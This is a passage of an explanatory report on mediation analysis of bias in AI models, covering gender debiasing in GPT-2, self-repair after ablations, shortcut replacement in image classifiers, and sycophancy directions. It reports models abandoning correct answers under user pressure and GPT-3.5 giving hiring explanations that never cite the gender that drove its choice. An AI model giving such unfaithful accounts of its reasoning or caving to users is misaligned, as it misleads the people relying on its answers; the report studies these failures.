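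Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, found strong interactions in a different setting. They looked for small sets of neurons that make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without examples in the prompt. Their method estimates each neuron's effect separately, then repeatedly revises the whole set. The revision matters because some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimates for French translation in Llama 3.2 3B made the right answer less likely. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing 64 or fewer neurons, under 0.1% of those in the attention heads, was usually enough to make the model perform the task. However, the model may not rely on the same neurons when it performs the task from examples in the prompt.

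The same caution applies to the neurons that Yan and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Using at most 15% of them, top-k reached an effect of 140.8 on the profession prompts and the joint search reached 8,655. Changing the profession to "man" or "woman" has a total effect of only 112.3. The search can exceed this because it inserts the new values where they raise the ratio and keeps the old values elsewhere, a combination that neither prompt produces. The ratio also grows without limit as the probability of the stereotypical pronoun approaches zero. The search therefore identifies neurons that can strongly control the pronoun, but its result is 77 times the total effect, so it cannot be the portion of that effect that those neurons ordinarily mediate.

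## What debiasing changed inside GPT-2

Researchers can repeat a mediation analysis after debiasing a model to see whether a concept's effect has shrunk or moved. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) did this for gender in GPT-2 small, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. They compared the original model with two debiased versions, then fine-tuned all three to detect toxic comments and measured the effects again.

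### Two debiasing methods

*Counterfactual data augmentation* (CDA) trains the model on text with the gendered words swapped. "The nurse said that she was tired" also appears as "The nurse said that he was tired", so the model sees both pronouns equally often after "nurse". "The man said that he" becomes "The woman said that she", which keeps the link between "man" and "he". In principle, CDA should remove the stereotype without changing the model's knowledge of gendered words.

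*Dropout*, normally used to prevent overfitting, sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) reasoned that dropout interrupts the attention mechanism that reinforces associations between words, so increasing it should weaken these associations, including gendered ones, without requiring a list of gendered words.

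Webster and colleagues tested dropout and counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) on BERT-large. One test measured the correlation between how strongly the model linked "she" to a profession and the share of women in that profession. Dropout lowered this correlation from 0.37 to 0.10, and CDA lowered it to 0.25. On a test of sentence similarity, CDA lowered the correlation from 0.56 to 0.06, while dropout lowered it only to 0.43. Dropout also reduced the model's score at identifying what pronouns refer to, from 0.93 to 0.88.

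Jeoung and Diesner applied both methods while training on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, with a dropout rate of 15% for GPT-2.

### Total effects after each correction

Jeoung and Diesner used the set-gender edit, which changes the profession to "man" or "woman", and the same total-effect formula as Vig and colleagues.

| Model | All professions | Male-stereotyped | Female-stereotyped |
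|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.865 | 3.964 | 30.227 |
| CDA | 2.046 | 2.792 | 25.953 |
| Dropout | 1.858 | 2.514 | 23.550 |
| Toxicity fine-tuning only | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.752 |
| CDA, then fine-tuning | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.979 |
| Dropout, then fine-tuning | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.502 |

CDA lowered the overall effect by 29% and dropout lowered it by 35%. Fine-tuning alone lowered it by 96%, although its data, a set of Wikipedia comments called Jigsaw, was unrelated to gender debiasing. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that fine-tuning may work as an extra debiasing phase.

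The first column, which averages over all professions, is hard to reconcile with the other two because it should not fall below both the male and female averages. Of the 169 professions Vig and colleagues used, 148 are stereotyped as male or female. The remaining 21 would need an average effect of about −37 to bring the baseline average down to 2.865, but a total effect can't be lower than −1. In the fine-tuned models, the overall figure equals the male figure to three decimals, even though the female figure is five to eight times larger.

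The baseline is also far below the 112 that Vig and colleagues found for the same model and professions. Some of the gap may be because Vig and colleagues used 17 sentence templates, while Jeoung and Diesner used 4. Before fine-tuning, both debiasing methods lower the effect in every column, so the direction of the change is probably right, but the sizes are much less certain.

### What moved

The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the first two layers, counting the word embedding as a layer, and these layers also changed most after debiasing and fine-tuning. Jeoung and Diesner recommend that future work concentrate on them. But larger effects can fall further, so a correction that halved every neuron's effect would still produce the biggest drop in these layers.

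The attention heads are a better place to look for rerouting, since the leading ones changed location:

| Model | Layers of the leading heads |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 |
| CDA | 1 and 5 |
| Toxicity fine-tuning only | 10 |
| CDA, then fine-tuning | 0 |

This could mean that CDA closed a path through layer 0 and that gender's influence continued through layers 1 and 5. It could also happen without rerouting. Suppose head A has an indirect effect of 0.10 and head B has one of 0.04. If a correction reduces A's effect to 0.02 and leaves B's unchanged, B becomes the leading head even though no more of the effect passes through it than before. To demonstrate rerouting, the researchers would have to show that B's effect had grown. They compare the models qualitatively, by displaying the attention weights of each model's top three heads on two prompts, "The driver transported the housekeeper to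 job because she" and the same sentence with "he".

Another problem is that two analyses of the same uncorrected model, GPT-2 small, differ about as much as the baseline and the CDA model do. Vig and colleagues found the strongest heads in the middle layers, whereas Jeoung and Diesner's baseline has them in layer 0. One of the leading heads after CDA, head 10 of layer 5, was already among the three strongest in the original GPT-2 that Vig and colleagues examined, so CDA may not be why it ranks highly in the CDA model.

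The attention weights show that this head still responds to gender after debiasing. It gives about 0.5 of its attention to the second half of "housekeeper" when the pronoun is "she" and about 0.2 when it is "he". This difference matches the stereotype, but the weights come from a single sentence.

### Other bias tests on the same models

Jeoung and Diesner also ran two standard bias tests. *CrowS-Pairs* uses pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so a model with no preference scores 50. *SEAT*, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, measures whether a model represents male and female names as closer to different subjects, such as career and family. The last column below shows how many of the six SEAT tests found a statistically significant association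 in GPT-2.

| Model | Total effect | CrowS-Pairs | SEAT associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.865 | 56.87 | 0 of 6 |
| CDA | 2.046 | 54.96 | 3 of 6 |
| Dropout | 1.858 | 57.63 | 3 of 6 |
| Toxicity fine-tuning only | 0.122 | 47.71 | 3 of 6 |
| CDA, then fine-tuning | 0.116 | 50.00 | 3 of 6 |
| Dropout, then fine-tuning | 0.092 | 52.67 | 4 of 6 |

Debiasing alone changed the CrowS-Pairs scores very little. The scores are all consistent with a test of 262 pairs, so CDA changed the count by five pairs and dropout changed it by two in the opposite direction. Jeoung and Diesner treat a lower score as less biased, but that holds only down to 50. Their BERT model with CDA and toxicity fine-tuning scores 42.37, which is slightly further from 50 than the uncorrected BERT's 57.25.

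SEAT results worsened after every correction. The paper's suggested explanation is that SEAT uses names while the debiasing methods act on pronouns. This could explain why SEAT results failed to improve, but not why new associations appeared, and dropout does not target pronouns. The two methods also gave similar results on the three tests that became significant: 0.862, 0.933 and 0.501 for CDA, and 0.850, 0.819 and 0.486 for dropout. The likelier cause is the extra training on WikiText-2, which both methods involved. A model trained on WikiText-2 with neither correction would settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

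### Two ways to reach zero

Zero is the wrong target for the total effect of set-gender, because an unbiased model would still score about 12 on the nurse prompt and a damaged model can score zero. A total effect of 0.122 therefore doesn't show that debiasing almost completely succeeded. The table compares the original GPT-2's ratios of "he" to "she" after "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" with those of four invented models.

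| Model | Ratio after "nurse" | Ratio after "man" | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.14 | 13.1 | 92.6 |
| Unbiased, knows that men are "he" | 1 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Stereotyped, partly damaged | 0.14 | 1.83 | 12.1 |
| Stereotyped, badly damaged | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Neutral, knows nothing about gender | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The badly damaged model has a total effect of zero, even though it is as stereotyped about nurses as the original and also predicts "she" for men. Changing the target to 12.1 doesn't solve the problem, because the partly damaged model reaches 12.1 with its stereotype unchanged. The total effect depends only on one ratio divided by the other, so any fall in the second ratio can look like a reduction in bias.

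After toxicity fine-tuning, the model probably no longer distinguishes professions from "man" and "woman" well when it predicts a pronoun. An effect of 0.122 means that the pronoun ratio rises by only 12% on average when "man" or "woman" replaces a profession. If the model still favoured "he" by 13.1 to 1 after "man", it would have to favour "he" by nearly 12 to 1 after "nurse", an extreme reversal of the stereotype, which is much less likely. In Vig and colleagues' study, a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights had a total effect of 0.12 on their profession prompts. The match is partly a coincidence because the templates differ, but both values are what a model that hasn't learned gender associations would produce.

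A model trained to classify comments won't necessarily stay good at predicting the next word. Jeoung and Diesner report that theirs detects toxicity with 95.0% accuracy, but this is little evidence of how well it predicts pronouns.

The swap-gender edit has a similar weakness. With this edit, an unbiased model does score zero, but so does a model that can't identify whom a pronoun refers to.

### What to report beside the effect

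The simplest remedy is to report both ratios. The ratio after "nurse" measures the stereotype and should be near 1, while the ratio after "man" measures gender knowledge and should stay high. The report should also include the combined probability of "he" and "she", which is 25.5% for the original GPT-2 after "The nurse said that". If both probabilities fell a thousandfold, the ratio and the total effect would stay the same, but the model would hardly ever produce either pronoun.

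*DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) is a benchmark built on this principle, with 1,522 sentences that give no clue to a person's gender and 984 that do. For each sentence, it measures the absolute difference between the probabilities of the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine word. The *gender-specific score* is the average difference on the gendered sentences, and the *gender-neutral score* is 1 minus the average difference on the neutral sentences. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, so a model that never prefers one gender scores zero.

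| Model | Gender-specific | Gender-neutral | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.02 | 63.91 | 60.82 |
| BERT-base with CDA | 34.05 | 86.44 | 48.85 |
| BERT-base with dropout | 55.17 | 68.59 | 61.15 |
| BERT-large | 64.83 | 58.70 | 61.61 |
| BERT-large with CDA | 44.34 | 84.26 | 58.11 |
| BERT-large with dropout | 19.70 | 91.09 | 32.40 |

CDA made BERT-base much more neutral on sentences where it should be neutral, but also on sentences where it should not be. Swapping words in matched pairs should have prevented this second effect. Dropout harmed BERT-base only a little but harmed BERT-large severely. BERT-large with dropout would still be the best of the six if judged only on the neutral sentences.

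After counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), BERT-base's top prediction was still a gendered word in 71% of the gendered sentences, compared with 80% before. Zakizadeh and colleagues therefore attribute the lower score mostly to the model being less confident about which gender fits. Their formula uses an absolute difference, which is just as large when the model confidently predicts the wrong gender, so it should be paired with a check that the predicted gender is correct.

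One reason for the trade-off is that stereotypes and gender knowledge share components. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared stereotyped prompts such as "The nurse is nice, isn't" with factual prompts such as "The woman is nice, isn't". They found the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to stereotyped predictions and set them to zero. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, which a benchmark containing only stereotyped prompts would have recorded as an improvement. But the probability of the correct answer on factual prompts also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. The model had preferred the correct answer on every factual prompt, but afterwards it preferred a wrong or neutral one about a tenth of the time.

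### Image and text paths in GLIP

Mediation studies of gender have also covered vision-language models. One such model, GLIP, finds objects in an image from a text list of object names. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and a fusion encoder that combines their outputs. In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how much of GLIP's gender bias comes through each encoder.

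For each object, the bias score takes the absolute difference between how often the model wrongly detects it in images of men and in images of women, then adds up these differences. On MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs, the score was 1.434. Zero is an unrealistic target here too, because comparing two random halves of the images of men gave 0.278, and doing the same for women gave 0.359. On the smaller PASCAL-Sentence set, the random splits gave 0.341 and 0.381, about half of the measured bias of 0.763.

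They removed gender from the image by masking the person's pixels, and from the text by replacing "man" or "woman" with "person":

| Dataset | Original bias | Person masked in the image | Gender removed from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 1.434 | 0.967 (−33%) | 1.212 (−15%) |
| PASCAL-Sentence | 0.763 | 0.664 (−13%) | 0.720 (−6%) |

The image path has about twice the effect of the text path. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference comes from the set-up, since the text was only a list of categories. Masking also removes the person's clothes, posture and outline, so it changes more than gender.

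The researchers then used attention heads as mediators, starting with the first layer of an encoder and adding one layer at a time. As they added layers, the indirect effect grew and the direct effect shrank. With the original image as input, setting the image encoder's heads to their values from the masked image produced about 53% of the drop in bias that masking produced. Doing the same in the fusion encoder lowered the bias by 0.260, or 56% of that drop. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because image information passes through both encoders in turn, so they partly measure the same effect. Intervening on images and text together also reduced the bias by more than either did alone, but by less than the sum of the two separate reductions.

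Weng and colleagues reduced the bias by weakening gender information in the image encoder. They replaced each detected face with a stock face of the other gender, then averaged the features of the original and altered images. Bias on MSCOCO fell by 22%, to 1.118, while detection accuracy fell only from 46.6 to 46.2. A similar correction in the text encoder cut the bias by 8% with no loss of accuracy. Since accuracy barely changed, the bias probably did not fall because the model became less capable. Weng and colleagues did not repeat the mediation analysis on the corrected model, so it is unknown which paths carry the remaining 78%.

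### How much passes through a single direction

A correction can also target something smaller than an encoder or a layer, such as a *direction*, which is a fixed pattern across the numbers that represent a word inside a model. Researchers can weaken or remove a direction. If one direction accounted for most of a shortcut's effect, removing it would be a precise fix that needs little computation.

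Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. For each of seven kinds of cue, they computed a direction as the difference between a model's average activations on prompts where it switched from the right answer to the cued one and on prompts where it kept the right answer. They then subtracted that direction from the activations at the last word of the prompt, choosing a strength for each model that kept at least 90% of its correct answers correct.

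This restored the right answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where a cue had changed it, depending on the model. A random direction restored under 5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figure varied with strength, from 7.4% at the cautious setting to 29.2% at the most effective one, where most of the cue's influence still remained.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that give a correct answer and abandon it when the user objects. They removed the capitulation direction from every layer, which fixes the mediator at zero for all inputs, so the switching that remains is a controlled direct effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of switching to a wrong answer fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3), or about a quarter. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the direction had no detectable effect, even though the direction predicted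 better than chance which answers the model would abandon. A direction can therefore contain information about a behaviour without mediating much of the effect.

A small group of attention heads can account for most of a cue's effect on a model's answers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, ran prompts containing a cue but reset eight heads to their outputs on the same prompt without the cue. In three models, this reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed, across four kinds of cue, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The 8% to 31% of answers that stayed changed are the natural direct effect relative to those eight heads. The heads played only a modest part when models wrote free-form answers, and in Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread over more heads.

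The two studies by Gupta and colleagues also disagree about where the bias comes from, again because of model competence. The earlier study found that most models rarely follow cues before alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Llama-3.1-8B switched to the cued answer 11 times before tuning and about 5,950 times after it. But a switch counts only if the model answers correctly without the cue, and the later study found that four of six untuned models could barely do so in the chat format. When the researchers gave both versions plain text, which untuned models can handle, the untuned models often followed the cues, and did so more than the tuned ones in four of the six families.

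## What takes over when a component or a cue is removed

Disabling part of a language model often changes the output by less than that part was contributing, because later parts of the network compensate. This is called *self-repair*. It happens within a single run, while the weights stay fixed, whereas the change in GPT-2's leading attention heads after debiasing followed further training. Self-repair makes it harder to remove a shortcut by disabling the components that carry it.

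### Measuring the Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace a severed one. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. One prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

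The model has 32 layers. Each has an attention part and an MLP part, which processes each word separately, and both add their outputs to the model's running sum. At the end, the model rescales this sum and converts it into a *logit* for every possible next word, a raw score that determines the word's probability. The measurement has three steps:

1. **Direct contribution.** The researchers take the output of one attention or MLP part and convert it into logits by itself, using the model's own final conversion and the rescaling factor from the original run. With that factor fixed, the contributions of all the parts add up to the final logits. The researchers record the contribution to the word that the model ranks first.
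2. **Ablation.** They run the prompt again, replacing that part's output with its output on a different prompt, and repeat this with 15 different prompts. The change in the top word's logit is the effect of removing the part.
3. **Compensation.** In the ablated run, they measure the direct contribution of every later part again and add up the changes from the original run.

In most layers, the top word's logit fell by less than the direct contribution from the first step, which is about how much it would have fallen if the later parts had not reacted. When the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than before. Late MLP parts also offset some of the loss, because they push the top word's logit down in the intact model and pushed it down less after the ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers,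 where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

At layer 23, a linear fit of compensation against direct contribution explained 92% of the variance. This measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for self-repair. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused it by training networks to cope with missing values.

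McGrath and colleagues call the first measurement the layer's direct effect and the second its total effect. Both start from the layer's output and treat everything after that layer as the mediator, whereas a concept's direct effect starts from a change in the input. A layer that adds 3 to the logit of "she" whatever the prompt implies about gender has a direct effect of 3 in their sense, but it mediates none of gender's effect. This report uses "direct contribution" for what a component itself adds to the output scores, to keep the two senses of "direct effect" apart.

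### A backup and a counterweight

Two invented models show why the distinction matters. In the first, C is 1 if the prompt contains a gender cue and 0 if it does not. Head A adds 3 to the score when the cue is present. Head B is a backup that supplies 80% of whatever A fails to provide:

A = 3C

B = 0.8 × max(0, 3C − A)

score = A + B

| Run | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
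| Cue | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| No cue, A patched in from the cue run | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cue, A removed | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Cue, A removed, B frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Head A supplies the whole score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6, and removing B alone does not change it. After a developer removes A, the cue still raises the score from 0 to 2.4, so 80% of its total effect (TE) remains. With a perfect backup, all of it would remain.

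The natural indirect effect (NIE) through A is 3, equal to the total effect, because patching A's active value into the run without the cue raises the score to 3. Removing A would still leave most of the cue's influence, though the NIE alone could suggest otherwise. The natural direct effect (NDE), measured by keeping A at 0 while the cue appears, is 2.4. The two natural effects add up to 5.4, more than the total of 3, because each head can produce most of the effect alone. This is the reverse of the grader with the score CM, whose natural effects were both 0.

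In the second model, a later head partly cancels head A's output instead of backing it up. Head A adds 5 to the score when the cue is present, and the later head subtracts 40% of whatever A adds, so the score is 3. Removing A also removes the later head's −2, so the score falls by 3 rather than 5. The Hydra measure counts this as the later head restoring 2 of the 5 lost points, or 40%. But the score is now 0 with or without the cue, so the cue's total effect is zero.

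A figure such as 70% compensation doesn't show how much of a concept's effect survives an ablation. To measure that, researchers have to change the concept in the ablated model and compute its total effect again. The same is true when a developer clamps neurons in a reward model.

### Backups, counterweights and rescaling in real models

GPT-2 small has real backup components. In the name task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues also used, three attention heads write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the correct and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

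A fully dormant backup, such as head B in the table, looks the same as a useless head when researchers test one head at a time in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the three main heads first and measured how much more each remaining head then mattered. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the method depends on knowing which heads to remove first.

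Other compensation occurs because removing a component also removes existing opposition to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is usually the cause of what looks like repair. They gave pairs of true and false statements to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict. They set these neurons to their values for the true statement, their values for the false one, and points in between, and recorded how later components responded.

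Of the 81 later components the researchers examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on would stay idle until the signal fell below some threshold. Of these 68, 52 worked against the main neurons and 16 worked with them. Straight lines fitted at three settings predicted the response at two further settings with a typical error of 9% of each component's range, but these two lay between the fitted settings, where any smooth curve would do fairly well. The researchers selected the 81 components because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion that work against the main neurons may be different elsewhere in the network.

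Some self-repair involves no other component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text and attributed possibly 30% of the compensation to the final rescaling, in which the model divides its running sum by a measure of the sum's size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to a word's logit of 10, and the rescaling raises the remainder by 2% after the head is removed, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. They also found that self-repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

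In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated these sources on the name task. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Other components supplied 0.51 logits of this, weaker suppression by counterweights supplied 0.32, and rescaling accounted for nearly all of the rest. They then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data, after removing enough heads from each to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only 0.12.

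Self-repair in large models may therefore be weaker than results from small models suggest. Size is probably not the only factor, though, because the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70%, on a different task and after a whole attention layer was removed.

An ablation can have a small effect for more than one reason. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) examines a model that matches images with text. Replacing the outputs of four gender-related heads with their averages reduced the gender-bias score only from 0.381 to 0.362. Other heads may have compensated, or most of the bias may never have passed through those four. The study also warns that neutralising a head can create a new bias by pushing predictions from one demographic group towards another.

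### Gender in a name and gender stated outright

An ablation can also fail because the same concept reaches the output through different components in different prompts. In a small experiment posted to an online forum in 2026, a master's student tested this on GPT-2 small. Twenty prompts implied gender through names, as in "Alice gave Bob the book because", and the model had to continue with the right pronoun. Another twenty used neutral names and stated the gender, as in "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because". The score was the logit of the right pronoun minus the logit of the wrong one.

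Patching identified five heads that seemed to matter for the prompts with gendered names. Setting them to zero lowered the average score on these prompts from 0.107 to −0.038, so the model no longer preferred the right pronoun. The student reports that the score on the prompts that stated the gender rose by 0.067, to 0.359. Taken at face value, this means a developer could stop the model from using names to infer gender without impairing its use of explicit statements.

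The evidence is weak. There were only twenty prompts of each kind, and the student gives the original score on the explicit prompts as 0.574 in one place, while the ablation results imply 0.292. If 0.574 is right, the ablation lowered that score by 0.215, more than it lowered the score on the prompts with gendered names. Ablating the heads that patching had picked out for the explicit prompts did not hurt performance on them, so the experiment did not locate the components that process stated gender. The two kinds of prompt also differ in more than how they express gender. "Alex, who is female" mentions only one gender, which the model could repeat, whereas a prompt about Alice and Bob requires it to choose between two people.

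A much larger comparison found that tasks shared more components. Veloso and Schütze located the set of components that Llama-3.1-8B uses for each of several gender tasks, then tested each set on the other tasks. The components for inferring gender from a stereotyped description worked fully for inferring it from a pronoun. The components for inferring gender from names transferred least well. The model may therefore process names partly separately, but its gender components do not divide neatly into one circuit for implicit cues and another for explicit ones.

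Testing the wrong cue can be as misleading as ablating the wrong heads. *It's How You Ask* (2026) independently varied the gender associated with a user's writing style and the gender of the name signed at the end of the prompt. Writing style affected the models' answers more than the name did. A correction that passes a test with swapped names might therefore leave the effect of writing style unchanged.

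### Replacing one shortcut with another

In all these cases, the same concept keeps its influence by another route. A correction can also eliminate a concept's influence but leave the model relying on a different shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a set of images called UrbanCars. A classifier must decide whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each image shows the car against a background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

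The researchers corrected only for the background, using methods that require a background label for each training image. Group DRO concentrates training on the groups with the highest error, subsampling discards images until the groups are equal in size, and last-layer retraining adjusts only the network's final layer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from images with the usual mix of cues to images where one or both cues are misleading.

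| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Subsampling | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |

With every method, correcting for the background reduced the loss from a misleading background but increased the loss from a misleading object. Correcting for the object had the opposite effect. With subsampling, for example, the loss from a misleading background grew from 15.4 to 60.2 points. With labels for both cues, group DRO reduced both losses, to 10.9 points for the background and 3.6 for the object.

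Li and colleagues conclude that mitigating one shortcut amplifies reliance on others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that the same pattern can appear without any amplification. Suppose the car adds 1 point towards the right answer. The background adds 2 points if it matches the car and subtracts 2 if it doesn't, and the object adds or subtracts 1.5 points in the same way. The classifier is right when the total is above zero.

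| Image | Original score | Score with the background ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Misleading object | 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Both misleading | 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The classifier now gets images with a misleading object wrong because the background no longer helps to outweigh the object, which has as much influence as before. In Alavi's theory, correcting for one shortcut can harm particular groups of images in this way but never lowers accuracy on the worst group. The UrbanCars results fit this theory, since all three corrections reduced the loss when both cues were misleading.

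Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds, where the background and a watermark were both clues to the answer. Training on images with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% on the worst group. These results do not prove that the methods Li and colleagues tested left the object's influence unchanged. One could check this by swapping the object in the same images before and after the correction and comparing how much the classifier's score changes. In the example above, swapping the object moves the score by 3 points both times.

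### What an analysis of the first concept leaves out

Now suppose a correction does replace one shortcut with the other, so that the background counts for 0 and the object for 3.5 instead of 1.5. An image with both cues matching still scores 4.5. Swapping the background now has no effect, while swapping the object moves the score by 7 points instead of 3. A mediation analysis of the background would give a TE, NDE and NIE of zero and would not measure the increase in the object's effect.

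In UrbanCars, the background and the object are chosen separately, each to match the car, so changing the background doesn't change the object. The object is a separate cause of the prediction, and naming it as the mediator wouldn't make its influence part of the background's effect.

Whether a change counts as rerouting or replacement depends on how the concepts are related in the world, not only on the model. The retrained grader, 2.5M, rewards only worked examples and could be a case of either. If writers add examples because they have more space, length still affects the grade through the examples, so its effect has been rerouted and appears in the total effect. If hard-working writers instead produce both longer answers and more examples, making an answer longer would not add examples. The total effect of length would then be zero, and the grader would have replaced one cue with another.

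After the replacement, scores would still differ between ordinary images with urban and country backgrounds, because the objects usually differ too. Anyone relying on this comparison would wrongly attribute the object's effect to the background. Detecting the replacement properly requires intervening on the object, so someone has to suspect the object's role first.

Checking only whether the prediction changes may miss cues that the model uses. Alavi trained classifiers on images with eight artificial shortcuts, where changing one rarely altered the answer because the other seven still supported it. A test that measured the change in the score found all eight shortcuts, but one that counted changed predictions found none in three of the five training runs.

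## Swapping only the gender of job candidates

Language models can explain their answers, but the explanations may not reveal the models' shortcuts. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether these explanations name the concepts that actually influence the answers. They measured a concept's influence as a direct effect, by editing that concept in a question and keeping the mediators fixed. The mediators here are all the other concepts in the question and its wording.

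### The nurse question

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man with high intelligence and a compassionate personality. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. They collected 100 answers to each version, discarding responses that did not choose a candidate.

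| | A is a man, B is a woman | A is a woman, B is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 26% | 70% |
| Chose B | 74% | 30% |
| Explanation credits traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanation credits age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanation credits gender | 0% | 0% |

The model chose the woman 74% of the time before the swap and 70% of the time after it. B would have remained the favourite if gender had not mattered, but being a woman rather than a man raised either candidate's chance of being chosen by 44 percentage points. None of the 200 explanations gave gender as a reason. Age could justify either choice. In one explanation, the model wrote that the 26-year-old woman may have more energy, and in another that the 54-year-old woman probably has more experience.

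The researchers wrote this question to provoke a misleading explanation, so they chose a job that people associate with women and gave only weak evidence for each candidate. The example shows that such explanations occur, but not how often.

### From one edit to a faithfulness score

To test many questions, Matton and colleagues used a second language model, GPT-4o, to edit them. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as the people's genders, what they were doing and where they were, and grouped these concepts into categories. It then rewrote the question by changing one concept at a time, either removing it or replacing its value, for example by swapping two people's genders. The researchers gave each version to the tested model 50 times.

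They define a concept's effect as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of answers after and before the edit. For each possible answer, this takes

P(answer after edit) × ln[P(answer after edit) / P(answer before edit)]

and adds up the results. The sum is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a concept has several edits, the researchers average over them. For the gender swap in the nurse question, the effect is

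0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.69 − 0.27 = 0.42.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of each distribution, so the researchers used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects in a dataset together. Each edit has its own coefficients for how much it shifts the answers. Within a category, these coefficients come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a shared variance. If several identity concepts have large effects, the estimated variance grows, which makes large effects more likely for other identity concepts too. Because the mean is zero, this does not make those effects more likely to go in the same direction.

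GPT-4o also identified which concepts each explanation cited as influences on the answer. The *faithfulness* of the explanations for a question is the correlation, across the question's concepts, between the size of each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it as an influence. A score near 1 means the explanations cite the more influential concepts more often, and a negative score means they tend to cite the less influential ones more often.

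A second hierarchical model pools these correlations, and the dataset's score is their average. A single correlation across all concepts and questions could be misleading. If some questions had both larger effects and more mentions than others, the overall correlation could be high even if the explanations mentioned the wrong concepts within every question.

### Results by model

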